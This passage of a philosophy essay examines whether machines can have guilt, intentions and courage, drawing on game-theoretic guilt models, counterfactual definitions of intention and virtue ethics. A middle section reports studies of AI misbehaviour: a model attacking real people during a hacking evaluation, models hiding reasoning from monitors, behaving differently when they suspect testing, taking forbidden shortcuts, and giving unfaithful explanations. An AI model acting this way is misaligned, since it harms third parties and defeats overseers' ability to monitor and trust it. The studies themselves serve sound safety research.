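| Guiltless defector | 0 | 18 | 0 |

Players copy others who are doing well, so successful strategies spread. In a large population, one strategy tends to replace another if it earns more when half of its opponents use each strategy. Social guilt passes this test against guiltless defectors, because 6.9 − 1 is more than 0 + 0. Non-social guilt fails it, because 7 − 11 is much less than 18 + 0. A player who feels guilty towards everyone keeps cooperating with someone who never cooperates in return.

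More generally, if there are *n* rounds, social guilt can replace guiltless defection when

*g* + (*n* + 1)*s* < (*n* − 1)(*b* − *c*).

With the numbers above, the inequality is 3.1 < 9. If checking on others reduced a player's payoff by 0.8 instead of 0.1, the left side would be 10.8 and social guilt would fail. Checking for guilt must therefore reduce the payoff only by a fairly small amount. Guilt must also be painful enough to make changing one's behaviour worthwhile. The model includes players who feel guilty every time they defect but keep defecting, and they do well unless *g* is greater than about *c*, because otherwise they lose less from guilt than they would from changing their behaviour.

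Too much guilt can also undermine cooperation. When guilt lowers a player's payoff more than cooperating does, guilt-prone players start to be replaced by players who always cooperate and so never have anything to feel guilty about. Guiltless defectors then exploit these cooperators and take over. In populations where everyone meets everyone, Cimpeanu and colleagues found the most cooperation when *g* was close to *c*.

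The results also depend on who meets whom. When the researchers put 900 players on a grid, each meeting only four neighbours, social guilt did well over a much wider range of costs, from about 1 to 8 when *b* was 2 and the cost of checking was low. Guilt-prone players formed clusters in which they mostly met one another. In networks of 1,000 players where a few had very many connections, even non-social guilt became common when *b* was 4.

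The model leaves out the possibility of faking. A player who could look guilty without lowering their own payoff, and keep defecting, would earn 18 against someone with social guilt, who would lose 11.1. *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, by Sarita Rosenstock and Cailin O'Connor (2018), includes fakers in a similar game where players sometimes defect by mistake and can apologise. In that game, guilt was more likely to evolve when it was hard to fake, when players interacted for a long time and when apologising did not lower a player's payoff too much.

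These results give a reason why guilt is painful, but the models count the pain only as a loss to the player. A fine of the same size would have the same effect if players could not avoid it and others could see them pay. This suggests that trust depends on something that involves a loss or is hard to fake, and that in humans guilt happens to meet that need.

### A robot with a number called guilt

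Ronald Arkin and Patrick Ulam (2009), in *An Ethical Adaptor*, designed a form of guilt for armed military robots. Before firing, the robot estimates how much harm it will do to civilians and their property. Afterwards it receives a report of the harm done. If the actual harm is worse than the estimate, a number called guilt goes up. When the number passes a threshold, the robot can no longer use its most destructive weapons, and when the number reaches a maximum, the robot can't use any. The number can't fall during the mission.

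This does one of the four jobs quite well. If a robot has killed more people than it predicted, its estimates or its information are probably wrong, so holding it back is sensible. Arkin and Ulam did not claim that the robot would feel anything.

But the number measures unexpected harm, not wrongdoing. Suppose the robot destroys an occupied house because headquarters wrongly reported that it was empty. The number rises just as it would if the robot had ignored a family standing at the window. A person might be horrified in both cases, but would have reason to feel guilty only in the second. If the robot correctly predicts that it will kill a family, and its instructions allow this, the number does not rise. The robot has no standard for judging whether its instructions are wrong.

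The number also doesn't lead to any repair. The robot doesn't call for a doctor, tell anyone what it has done, or work out which of its decisions caused the harm so that it can make better ones. Many laptops slow down when they overheat, and calling the temperature "guilt" wouldn't change how they work.

Engineers could add some of what is missing. A more advanced machine might compare its own decisions with moral standards, identify the one that was wrong, warn the people affected and change how it decides in future. Someone who holds the capacity view could accept that this performs the function of conscience without any feeling, if the machine did these things because it understood that it had done wrong. The machine would still have no pain to show anyone, but that may matter less than it would for a person, because engineers can inspect the machine's records and test it thousands of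 times, whereas the owner of the scraped car could judge the stranger only by a voice on the telephone.

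## Whether behaviour can reveal intention

When a man holds a door open for us, we assume he meant to, though we see only his hand on the door. We know our own thoughts directly but have to work out other people's from what they do and say, which philosophers call the problem of other minds. If we accept people as moral agents without seeing their intentions, it may seem unfair to ask a machine to prove that it has intentions.

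### The argument from other minds

Tollon (2019), in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, uses this thought against Johnson, who thinks that a moral agent must be able to form an intention to act. He builds on Floridi and Sanders's remark that we have no reliable access to other agents' minds, and makes the same case in *Do others mind?*. His argument comes to this:

1. We cannot verify that other people have intentions, because we only infer them from behaviour.
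2. If moral agents needed inner states that we could verify, we could not count other people as moral agents.
3. Any acceptable theory must count most people as moral agents.
4. Therefore, moral agency does not require inner states.

The premises imply only that moral agency can't require *verified* inner states. Johnson requires agents to have intentions, but doesn't require anyone to be able to prove that they have them. Himma's distinction between being a moral agent and being recognisable as one also applies.

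Tollon seems to see part of the problem. He says he isn't denying inner states any role, and at one point concludes that a theory that includes people can require no more than "apparent" inner states. But something has apparent intentions if it behaves as though it had intentions, so this requirement is close to the one Sullins sets for robots.

The argument also leaves out how much the evidence can vary in strength. If my neighbour burns her hand and cries out, I have good reason to think she is in pain, because she has a nervous system like mine and I cry out when I am in pain. If a chatbot says it is sorry, another good explanation is that its makers trained it on a vast amount of human writing, including many apologies. An apology is therefore weaker evidence of remorse from the chatbot than from my neighbour. This does not prove that the chatbot has no inner states, but it is fair to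 ask for more evidence from machines than from people.

Johansson's "as if" proposal is a more cautious response to the problem of other minds. In *The Functional Morality of Robots* (2010), she argues that we should judge robots as we judge people, by watching what they do and listening to the reasons they give. This treats behaviour as evidence for inner states, not as a replacement for them.

Whether behaviour is evidence of intention or is enough by itself matters when new evidence appears. Suppose a robot in a care home comforts a widow so well that the staff treat it as if it meant to be kind. An engineer then discovers that it has been playing an actor's recordings, one for each situation its makers anticipated. Anyone who took the robot's behaviour as evidence of kindness now has a reason to reconsider. Someone who thinks the behaviour was enough by itself has no such reason, as long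 as the robot keeps behaving the same way.

### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagines a machine that stores every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour, all written in advance by programmers. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that sentence and prints the next line. When the judge replies, it finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. Every answer makes sense because a programmer chose it, and Block thinks the machine itself is no more intelligent than a toaster.

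The machine would do equally well on moral questions. Suppose the judge says her brother has asked her to hide his illness from their mother. The machine finds the matching entry in its table and prints, "Has he told you why he doesn't want her to know?" This is a good question, but nothing in the machine has weighed the brother's privacy against the mother's wish to help him. A programmer may have done that years earlier. If Block is right, even perfect moral answers do not guarantee that their source has thought about morality or intends to help.

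A defender of the behavioural view can reply that nobody could build such a machine. If the judge could say any of 1,000 sensible things at each turn, a table covering ten turns would need 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, entries. Thirty turns would need 10⁹⁰, more than the about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

This supports treating good answers as evidence of thinking, though it doesn't rescue the claim that good answers are all there is to thinking, because Block only needs the machine to be possible in principle. A real machine that keeps answering well in cases its makers never considered can't be looking the answers up, so it must be working them out somehow. It might still be working out what a thoughtful person would say, without caring whether the brother or the mother comes to harm.

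### Defining intention by what would change the agent's mind

What an agent would have done in other circumstances can reveal more about its intentions than what it actually did. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, use this idea to define intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) develop the definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, using the example of Alice, who waters her plants but would not bother if they were certain to grow anyway. She therefore waters them with the intention of making them grow.

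Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that the agent chooses whatever action it expects to be best by its own lights. In slightly simplified notation, an agent that does *a* intends to affect a set of outcomes *O* if, for at least one alternative action *a′*,

Σ Pr(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*) ≤ Σ Pr(*s*) × *u*(*a′*, *O*ₐ, *s*)

and if no smaller set of outcomes would make this true. Here *s* is a way the agent thinks the world might be, and Pr(*s*) is how likely the agent thinks it is. The left side adds up the value to the agent of doing *a*, weighted by these probabilities. The right side does the same for *a′*, except that the outcomes in *O* stay as *a* would have made them. If the inequality holds, the agent has no reason to prefer *a* once those outcomes are certain.

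Suppose two robots must each choose between two routes. Route A uses 10 units of energy and passes an injured walker, whom any robot on that route will rescue. Route B uses no energy and passes nobody. Robot 1 values the rescue at 50. Robot 2 places no value on the rescue but values the scenery on route A at 15.

| | Robot 1 | Robot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score for route A | 50 − 10 = 40 | 15 − 10 = 5 |
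| Score for route B | 0 | 0 |
| Score for route B if the rescue is certain either way | 50 | 0 |
| Would it then switch to B? | Yes | No |

Both robots take route A and rescue the walker, so a video of them would show no difference. For Robot 1 the inequality is 40 ≤ 50, which is true, so it intended the rescue. For Robot 2 it is 5 ≤ 0, which is false, so the rescue was a side effect. If route B had offered the same scenery, Robot 2 would have scored 15 there and switched, so it intended to enjoy the view.

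The same method separates Kant's self-interested shopkeeper from one who is honest on principle. If both were sure that overcharging a child would not harm their reputations, only the principled one would still have a reason not to do it.

The condition about smaller sets is for agents with more than one aim. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, Louis plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead, and he values each death at 50. Leaving aside the risk of prison, planting the bomb scores 100. If only one of them were going to die anyway, doing nothing would score 50, so Louis would still plant the bomb. Doing nothing scores 100 only if both deaths are certain, so Louis intends to kill both. If he had wanted only Rufus dead, the method would not count Sibella's death as intended.

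### Which alternatives to compare

The result can depend on which alternative actions we consider. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine someone who can save Tom and Jim, save George, or do nothing. He values each life at 10 and subtracts 1 for the time and trouble of either rescue. Saving Tom and Jim would also ruin his new shoes, for which he subtracts another 10.5. That option is therefore worth 8.5 to him and saving George is worth 9, so he saves George.

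If we compare saving George only with doing nothing, the rescuer intended to save George, and protecting his shoes was not part of his intention. If we also compare it with saving Tom and Jim, he intended to protect his shoes, because he would have saved the two men if the shoes had been safe. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think that we should sometimes include whatever society regards as the moral choice in the comparison. This gives the right answer in this case, since most people would want to know about the shoes. But it means that observers may need moral standards of their own before they can say what an agent intended.

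Ward and colleagues find a different fault in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention. The definition has extra conditions for intending a particular result, since a surgeon whose patient dies meant to affect whether the patient lived but did not intend the death. One condition is that the result must be the best the agent could have got. Ward and colleagues imagine a video app whose program scores points whenever the user keeps watching. It scores highest when the user falls asleep with the app running, which it can't bring about. Under this condition, the program counts as intending the user to keep watching only when the user is asleep. Ward and colleagues correct this by judging intention separately in each set of circumstances, so that an agent can intend only what it believes it can affect.

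### Looking for intentions in real systems

We can't usually read an AI system's values from a table, as we can with the two robots. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a second definition that uses behaviour alone. Under it, an agent intended an outcome if it changes what it does when we make that outcome certain. They prove that this definition agrees with their first, which is based on the agent's beliefs and values, if the agent always makes the best choice available, however its circumstances change, and changes course only when it gains by doing so.

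People often don't meet this condition. A woman who began taking the long way to work to avoid roadworks may still take it a month after they finish. The behavioural definition implies that she never meant to avoid the roadworks, but she did mean to at first and now takes the route out of habit.

The definition works well for some machines. In the video game CoinRun, the player runs right, past obstacles, to reach a coin at the end of the level. Researchers trained a program that did this reliably and seemed to be aiming for the coin. When they put the coin directly in front of the program, it still ran to the end of the level, so the coin had not been its goal. Another program, trained with coins in many different places, changed course to reach the coin. In the original game, both programs would have run to the same spot.

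Ward and colleagues also tried the method on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. A user asked whether to chew aspirin during a suspected heart attack, and GPT-4 told him to call an ambulance and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 answered the question about aspirin. Ward and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 had intended to get an ambulance to him. In another test, they instructed it to make the user say "banana". It gave hints about yellow fruit until the user said the word, and kept hinting if the user said "apple" instead.

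A third test went wrong. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. The added sentence was meant to change only what the user knew, but it most likely caused the refusal by drawing attention to what the instructions were for. The test would instead count the refusal as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to teach him to make explosives, because it stopped helping once he already knew how. This problem is common in tests of language models, because the usual way to make an outcome certain is to tell the model about it, and telling it may affect its answer for other reasons.

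### What the definition leaves out

Ward and colleagues define the intention *with which* an agent acts, which they distinguish from an intention for the future. A man who has decided by Wednesday to visit his mother on Sunday already intends to go, even if he has done nothing about it yet. If intention is a commitment that guides what an agent does, the definition captures how intention guides action better than it captures the commitment.

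It also leaves out harm that an agent foresees but doesn't want. In another of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would have lit the fire whether or not the car would survive, so he did not intend to destroy it. Lawyers sometimes call this indirect intent, and Alice would blame him for it. An account of what moral agents are responsible for therefore has to cover more than what they intend.

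The definition also doesn't cover why an agent values something. Robot 1 values the rescue at 50, but the number would be the same if it cared about the walker, if it thought rescuing people was right, or if its makers had typed in "50". We could sometimes find out more by changing other facts, such as whether it gets a reward for each rescue. But on the capacity view, a moral agent needs to see the walker's injury as a reason to help, and a score alone can't express that.

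Finally, the definition may attribute intentions to things that have no minds. Ward and colleagues accept that the behavioural version applies to a very wide range of systems. A satnav recommends a detour to get the driver home by six, and stops recommending it once the main road would also get her there by then, so it seems to intend that she gets home by six. One of Block's tables would also pass if it had an entry for every change we might make. Someone who thinks that having an intention is just behaving in the right way in all circumstances can accept this, but Johnson could not, because she thinks that an intention is a mental state that causes the behaviour. For her, the example of the two robots would show how to tell which intention an agent has, once we already know that it has some.

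### The moral Turing test

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a test of whether a judge can tell a machine from a person in conversation. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser (2000) consider a moral version in *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent*. The judge asks only about morality, and the machine passes if the judge can't identify it more often than chance.

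Allen and colleagues objected that this test rewards talking well about morality, whereas many people think an agent's actions matter more. A judge could instead read descriptions of what a person and a machine had each done, but might then recognise the machine because it behaved too well. They therefore considered asking the judge which of the two acted *less* morally, so that a machine passes if judges don't pick it more often than the person. Even this standard might be too low, since people often behave badly and we may want machines to do better.

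Their worry about machines that do too well proved justified. In a version of the test published in 2024, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues showed 299 American adults pairs of passages explaining why some act was or was not wrong, one written by a person and one by GPT-4. Participants who did not know the source rated GPT-4's passages better on almost every measure, including how virtuous and trustworthy the writer seemed. When the researchers then revealed that a computer had written one of each pair, participants identified which one more often than chance, so GPT-4 failed the test, possibly because its answers were too good.

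Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) found something similar when they compared GPT-4o with the *New York Times* advice column "The Ethicist". People rated the model's advice on 50 dilemmas as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than the columnist's. Both studies show that language models can write convincingly about morality, but they cannot show that a model intends anything by it, because participants saw only the finished text and Block's machine would produce equally convincing text.

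### Right answers and right reasons

Some researchers have therefore recently asked what a model's answers depend on. In *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models*, Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) distinguish giving morally appropriate answers from giving them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. Researchers can look for this difference as Ward and colleagues look for intentions, by changing one thing and seeing whether the answer changes.

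Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) asked language models for advice on moral dilemmas and varied the wording of the questions, which should make no difference to the advice. Most of the models tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, while people did not. A model with this bias might tell a nurse that she should not report a colleague's mistake, and also that she should not keep quiet about it. Whatever reasons it gave her, its advice would depend partly on how she worded the question.

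Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether models mention what influences them. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's choice. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and an honest account would have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Those models are now old, and the questions weren't moral ones, but the result is a reason not to treat a model's explanation as a record of why it did something. (People also give false explanations of their own choices, so this doesn't show that the models had no reasons.)

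A more serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model. In July 2026, while the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing its hacking skills, the model tried to attack real people unconnected with the test by tampering with software they relied on. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were only part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

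This makes it hard to say what the model intended, because definitions of intention based on an agent's beliefs require us to know those beliefs. If the model's written reasoning shows what it believed, it did not mean to harm anybody real, but if its answers to direct questions show this instead, it knew about the harm and went ahead. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when a model has written that the situation is simulated. This is sensible because the model did carry out the attack, and what it wrote may not be the reason it did so.

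### When observation changes what we see

A model's written reasoning seems to be the closest we have to a view of its intentions, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, describes a test in which researchers asked models to leave particular things out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, and Google DeepMind has acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon model is harder to monitor than earlier versions.

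The absence of a plan from a model's reasoning is therefore weak evidence that the model has none. But AISI's test doesn't show that models hide their intentions unprompted, since the researchers told them what to leave out. A model could also leave something out without aiming to deceive anyone. If a developer penalised a model for writing about shortcuts, the model might write about them less, as a child scolded for talking about sweets may stop mentioning them without planning to steal any.

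Tests of behaviour have a different weakness in that a model may recognise them. 凤凰网 reported that in 96% of the runs of one test before the model's release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

If a model behaves well while it suspects a test, we can't tell from that alone whether it intends to behave well or to do well in tests. But evidence that a model considered this possibility doesn't show that the suspicion changed its behaviour, because it could have acted the same way anyway. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic has published little about how far such suspicions change what Mythos 5.2 does.

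One way to find out is to vary whether the model believes it is being observed. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried this with Claude Fable 5.2 in a task that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. The sentence made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The experiment took only a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. If they hold up, Fable 5.2's restraint in that task depended partly on being told that its behaviour was being measured.

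## What a system would need to be called courageous

Words such as "honest" and "courageous" describe what an agent is like as well as what it does. A shop assistant who is honest only while the manager is watching often does the right thing, but few people would call her an honest person. A similar doubt applies to Claude Fable 5.2, which took far fewer forbidden shortcuts in peralice's experiment when told that someone was measuring its behaviour.

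Courage is a useful virtue to examine because it seems to involve a particular feeling, fear. If courage requires fear, a system that cannot feel it cannot be courageous, even if it rescues many people.

### Aristotle's conditions

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that people can do what a virtuous person would do without being virtuous. An act comes from virtue only if the agent:

- knows what he is doing;
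- chooses the act, and chooses it for its own sake;
- acts from a firm and settled character.

Suppose a woman pulls a boy out of a canal. The boy is equally safe in each of the following cases. If she thought she was grabbing a floating bag, she fails the first condition. If she did it only for a reward his parents had offered, she fails the second. If she is usually indifferent to people in trouble and went in on a drunken whim, she fails the third.

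Aristotle thinks courage means feeling fear and confidence rightly. A courageous person fears the right things, to the right degree and at the right time, and stands firm because it is noble to do so. Cowards feel too much fear, and rash people feel too much confidence. He says someone who feared nothing would be a kind of madman. He also thinks sudden danger reveals courage best, because people have no time to calculate and have to act from character.

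He describes five states that only resemble courage:

- Citizens may stand firm in battle to win honours or to avoid punishment and disgrace.
- Professional soldiers may stand firm because they know from experience that the danger is small, and run when it turns out to be great.
- Angry people may charge at danger as wounded animals do.
- Optimists may be confident because they have won so often before.
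- Some people don't know that they are in danger.

Each of these people would act differently if one fact changed. The citizen would run if there were no penalty, and the ignorant man would run if someone told him the truth. Aristotle therefore relies on something like the counterfactual tests of intention, and anyone who observed behaviour in enough circumstances could draw most of his distinctions. Fear is harder to detect from behaviour, because a frightened person and a calm one might make all the same choices.

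### Virtue as whatever reliably does good

Julia Driver, in *Uneasy Virtue* (2001), defines a virtue as a character trait that reliably produces good. She denies that virtue requires any particular inner state, partly because some virtues seem to depend on ignorance. In her view, modest people underestimate themselves, so a violinist who knew exactly how good she was and played it down would not be modest. If Driver is right, Aristotle's requirement of knowledge fails for at least one virtue. A critic could reply that modest people needn't be mistaken about themselves, and may just not care much how they compare with others.

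On Driver's account, whether a trait is a virtue depends on the world as well as the agent. A readiness to run into burning buildings may be a virtue where fires spread slowly, but it may not be where roofs usually collapse within a minute and leave the fire brigade with a second person to rescue.

Driver's definition separates virtues from other traits, but it doesn't distinguish courage from other virtues. A habit of testing smoke alarms might save more lives than a habit of running into fires, yet nobody would call it courageous. To explain the difference, we have to mention danger and perhaps fear. *Be Not Afraid* (Paytas, 2021) lists Driver among the many philosophers who think courage involves overcoming fear for the sake of the good.

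### Whether courage needs fear

The common view that courage means mastering fear explains why people admire a man who is terrified of water but wades into a river to save a stranger. Paytas thinks this view overlooks people who are even more admirable. He imagines a soldier alone on a dangerous mission in enemy territory. Her heart is racing, and she could turn back and claim she was ambushed, but she has no urge to do so. On the common view she isn't courageous, because she has no fear to overcome.

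For Paytas, fear is bodily arousal together with an urge to avoid danger that wouldn't immediately go away if the agent judged that she ought to face it. A racing heart alone isn't fear. Paytas gives the example of two boxers before a title fight who both have sweaty palms and a fast pulse. The challenger can't wait to start, while the champion is thinking of faking an injury, so only the champion is afraid. Wanting to avoid a danger isn't always fear either. A retired boxer might leave a pub to avoid a fight with a stranger because he thinks brawling is pointless. If he would lose all desire to leave as soon as he judged that he ought to stay, he isn't afraid.

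This definition allows him to rank three ways of facing danger. Suppose three volunteers have to launch a lifeboat in a storm, and all of them judge that they should go:

- The first still wants to stay ashore but forces himself to go, which Paytas calls fortitude.
- The second is afraid, thinks about the people in the water, and stops wanting to stay, which he calls courage.
- The third has no desire to stay once she has judged that she should go, which he calls fearlessness.

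Paytas considers fearlessness the best of these. The third volunteer's desires agree with her judgement, and she is more reliable because she has no urge that might overcome it. He also thinks that fear shows an excessive concern for one's own safety. He answers the objection that overcoming fear is the greater achievement by arguing that a fearless person has probably worked for years to become so.

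That reply doesn't cover people who never had much fear. The argument also depends on the agent's judgement being sound. Huckleberry Finn judged that he ought to report Jim, but a contrary feeling stopped him. Similarly, a recruit convinced that he ought to die for a worthless hill may be better off with some fear that persists despite his conviction.

Gopal Sreenivasan defends fear for a different reason in *Emotion and Virtue*. Barney (2023) explains in *Gopal Sreenivasan, Emotion and Virtue* that Sreenivasan thinks people need emotions to notice what matters in a situation. A courageous person's well-adjusted tendency to fear lets her recognise how dangerous an action is. Cleverness and moral knowledge help her decide whether it is worth doing anyway. Sreenivasan defines courage as persevering in the face of danger when, and because, it is worthwhile.

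Barney objects that courage doesn't always involve persevering towards a goal. A student who throws a petrol bomb at an invader's tank may be courageous without having any plan. She also finds a puzzle in Sreenivasan and Aristotle's view that courageous people feel some fear. Aristotle says they feel less of it than others. It seems to follow that people become more courageous as their fear decreases, until they have none and suddenly aren't courageous at all.

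Socrates is a famous example of the puzzle. He argued that death was nothing to fear and faced his execution calmly, yet most people think he was courageous. Barney considers the answer that he must have been afraid underneath, but notes that this comes close to making him a hero for arguing in bad faith. Another answer is that courage requires taking a danger seriously, which people usually do by fearing it. This works for the soldier, but less well for Socrates, who denied that death would be a loss.

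### A woman with almost no fear

A patient known as S.M. feels almost no fear. A rare disease destroyed her amygdala, a region that helps to produce fear, on both sides of her brain. She was 44 and had normal intelligence and language when Justin Feinstein and colleagues studied her, according to *(Why) Do You Like Scary Movies?*, a review of research on horror films.

For *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (2011), researchers took S.M. to an exotic pet shop and a haunted house, and showed her frightening films. She had told them she hated snakes, but in the shop she held one for about three minutes and asked 15 times whether she could touch the larger, more dangerous ones. She never rated her fear there above 2 out of 10. Years earlier, a man had held a knife to her throat in a park. She said she had not felt afraid, and she walked through the same park the next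 day.

S.M. can feel fear in some situations. In 2013, Feinstein and colleagues reported that she and two other patients with similar damage panicked when they breathed air containing 35% carbon dioxide. *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions*, a review that predates the pet shop visit, had warned against equating the amygdala with fear, partly because infant monkeys with amygdala damage showed more fear than those without it when they met other monkeys.

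Nobody would call S.M. courageous for pestering a shopkeeper for a venomous snake. One possible explanation is that she felt no fear, and another is that she had no good reason to take the risk. If she ran into a burning house to save a child, knowing that she might die, many people would call her courageous even if she felt no fear.

Her case gives some support to Sreenivasan, because she knew that snakes were dangerous, yet this knowledge did little to restrain her. It doesn't refute Paytas, whose fearless soldier has no urge to avoid danger when she judges that she ought to face it, but would still keep away from the snakes. The case also can't show that every agent needs fear to respond properly to danger, because it involves one patient with an unusual brain, and a machine might respond properly without fear.

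### Bomb-disposal operators

In *Development of Courage in Military Personnel in Training and Performance in Combat*, Rachman (1982) reports on British soldiers who disposed of bombs in Northern Ireland. They dealt with 31,273 incidents between 1969 and September 1981, and 17 of the soldiers died. About one in four received a decoration for gallantry.

Rachman treats fear as three things that don't always go together: what people do, what they say they feel, and how their bodies react. He defines courage as carrying on despite feeling afraid or having unpleasant bodily reactions, and fearlessness as carrying on without either. He thinks practice turns courage into fearlessness, so a novice parachutist needs courage to jump but a veteran may not.

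In *An Experimental Analysis of Fearlessness and Courage* (1983), David Cox, Richard Hallam, Kieron O'Connor and Rachman compared decorated operators with equally competent undecorated ones. When the participants made difficult discriminations under threat of an electric shock, the decorated men's hearts beat more slowly. *Fear/Anxiety and Sleep Deprivation Combine to Predict Courage* lists seven decorated operators, seven undecorated operators and seven civilians. It also says that the decorated men were more accurate, but Rachman's own report says that they did as well as their colleagues and differed in how their bodies reacted.

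By Rachman's definition, the army seems to have given its medals for courage to the men who were closest to being fearless. The evidence is limited because the groups were tiny and facing a threatened shock is different from facing a bomb. The men might also have become calmer because of what they did to earn their medals.

*Second Year Report* (Rachman, 1990) gives preliminary results from a later study that addressed the last problem by testing 28 operators before they went to Northern Ireland. The two men who were later decorated had scored 58 and 59 for anxiety, against a group average of 147.5. Both also had fairly low heart rates under stress. But another man with a high heart rate and mild anxiety had an excellent tour, and two decorated men are too few to establish a pattern.

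Heart rate and reported anxiety were only weakly related, with correlations mostly between 0.20 and 0.25. Whether a man was afraid may therefore depend on which one we measure. This complicates the view that courage means mastering fear, because the same man could be courageous by one measure and fearless by the other.

Medals show how people use the word "courage", though people could be using it badly. Still, a man who walked up to 50 live bombs seems courageous even though his pulse was slow, because he knew that a bomb could kill him and thought that the people nearby were worth the risk.

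### Five possible requirements

These accounts and cases suggest five things that a courageous agent might need:

1. **Something of its own to lose.** An operator who steers a remote-controlled robot towards a bomb from behind a thick wall may be highly skilled, but he isn't risking much.
2. **A representation of that risk.** A toddler who crawls along a cliff edge is in danger but doesn't know it.
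3. **A pull to avoid it.** The man who is terrified of water has this, and S.M. had very little of it in the pet shop.
4. **An end that it judges to be worth the risk.** A teenager who runs across a motorway for a bet takes a serious risk for almost nothing.
5. **Constancy across situations.** Someone who went into the canal on a drunken whim might walk past tomorrow.

The accounts disagree about which of them are necessary:

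| Requirement | Aristotle | Mastering fear | Paytas on fearlessness | Sreenivasan | Driver on virtue in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something to lose | Yes, above all one's life | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Representing the risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the help of fear | No |
| A pull to avoid it | Yes, to the right degree | Yes, and the agent must overcome it | No, and any initial pull must stop once the agent judges that she should act | Yes, if well adjusted | No |
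| An end worth the risk | Yes, and a noble one | Usually | Yes | Yes | No, but the trait must do good |
| Constancy | Yes | Not for a single act | Yes | Yes, though not perfect | Yes |

Constancy should mean that an agent's courage doesn't depend on irrelevant facts, such as whether anyone is watching. It can't require facing every kind of danger, since, as Barney points out, we don't particularly expect people who are courageous in one way to be courageous in others. A mountaineer, for example, may be afraid to contradict her boss.

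Having something to lose is the hardest requirement to apply to machines. If a company keeps a copy of a robot's software and an insurer will pay for a new body, it isn't obvious that the robot could lose anything in a fire. Véliz would say that nothing can matter to a robot that feels nothing. Semler could say that the fire would stop the robot from doing something it wanted to do. *A for Artificial, but Also Alien* (2024) argues that an AI's virtues would differ from ours because its body, needs and sense of time would differ. A robot with a hundred copies might have little reason to worry about being destroyed but good reason to worry about someone changing its goals.

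### Three robots at a fire

Suppose three robots stand outside a burning house with a child inside. Each values saving the child at 100 and staying outside at 0.

Robot 1 does not represent danger to itself, so it scores going in at 100. Robot 2 expects to lose something it values at 30 in the fire, so it scores going in at 100 − 30 = 70. Robot 3 makes the same calculation, but the heat also puts it into a fear-like state, which removes "go in" from its list of options. Another part of its program can restore the option, but only if the score is above 50. The score is 70, so it goes in.

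A neighbour would see three robots do the same thing. They would behave differently if the expected loss were greater:

| Expected loss | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Goes in | Goes in (70) | Goes in (70 is above 50) |
| 60 | Goes in | Goes in (40) | Stays out (40 is below 50) |
| 120 | Goes in | Stays out (−20) | Stays out (−20) |

For Aristotle, Robot 1 is like people who don't know they are in danger. Robot 2 knows about the danger but feels no fear, so it doesn't feel what a courageous person would. Robot 3 comes closest to courage, if its state counts as fear. But one rescue can't show that any of them has a settled character, and Aristotle would also want to know whether the robot chose the rescue for its own sake.

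If courage is mastering fear, only Robot 3 can have it. Paytas's ranking would put Robot 2 above Robot 3, because Robot 3 only has something like fortitude. But he would not call Robot 2 fearless just because it has no fear. He says that a fearless person, unlike a robot without values, can care deeply about people and ideals. To be fearless in his sense, Robot 2 would have to care about the child, and a score of 100 can't establish that it does.

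Sreenivasan values fear because it helps people notice danger, but Robot 3's expected loss already includes the danger. The robot's fear-like state adds no information and stops it from making a worthwhile rescue when the loss is 60, so its fear-like tendency is badly adjusted. Robot 2 judges the danger correctly without any such tendency, so Sreenivasan would have to either deny that Robot 2 is courageous or accept that fear is only the human way of noticing danger.

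On Driver's account, whether a robot's disposition is a virtue depends on its effects over many fires. If the scores reflect the real benefits and losses, Robot 2's disposition does the most good, because Robot 1 goes in even when the loss outweighs the rescue and Robot 3 stays out even when going in would do more good than harm. All three dispositions could still be virtues if most fires are small.

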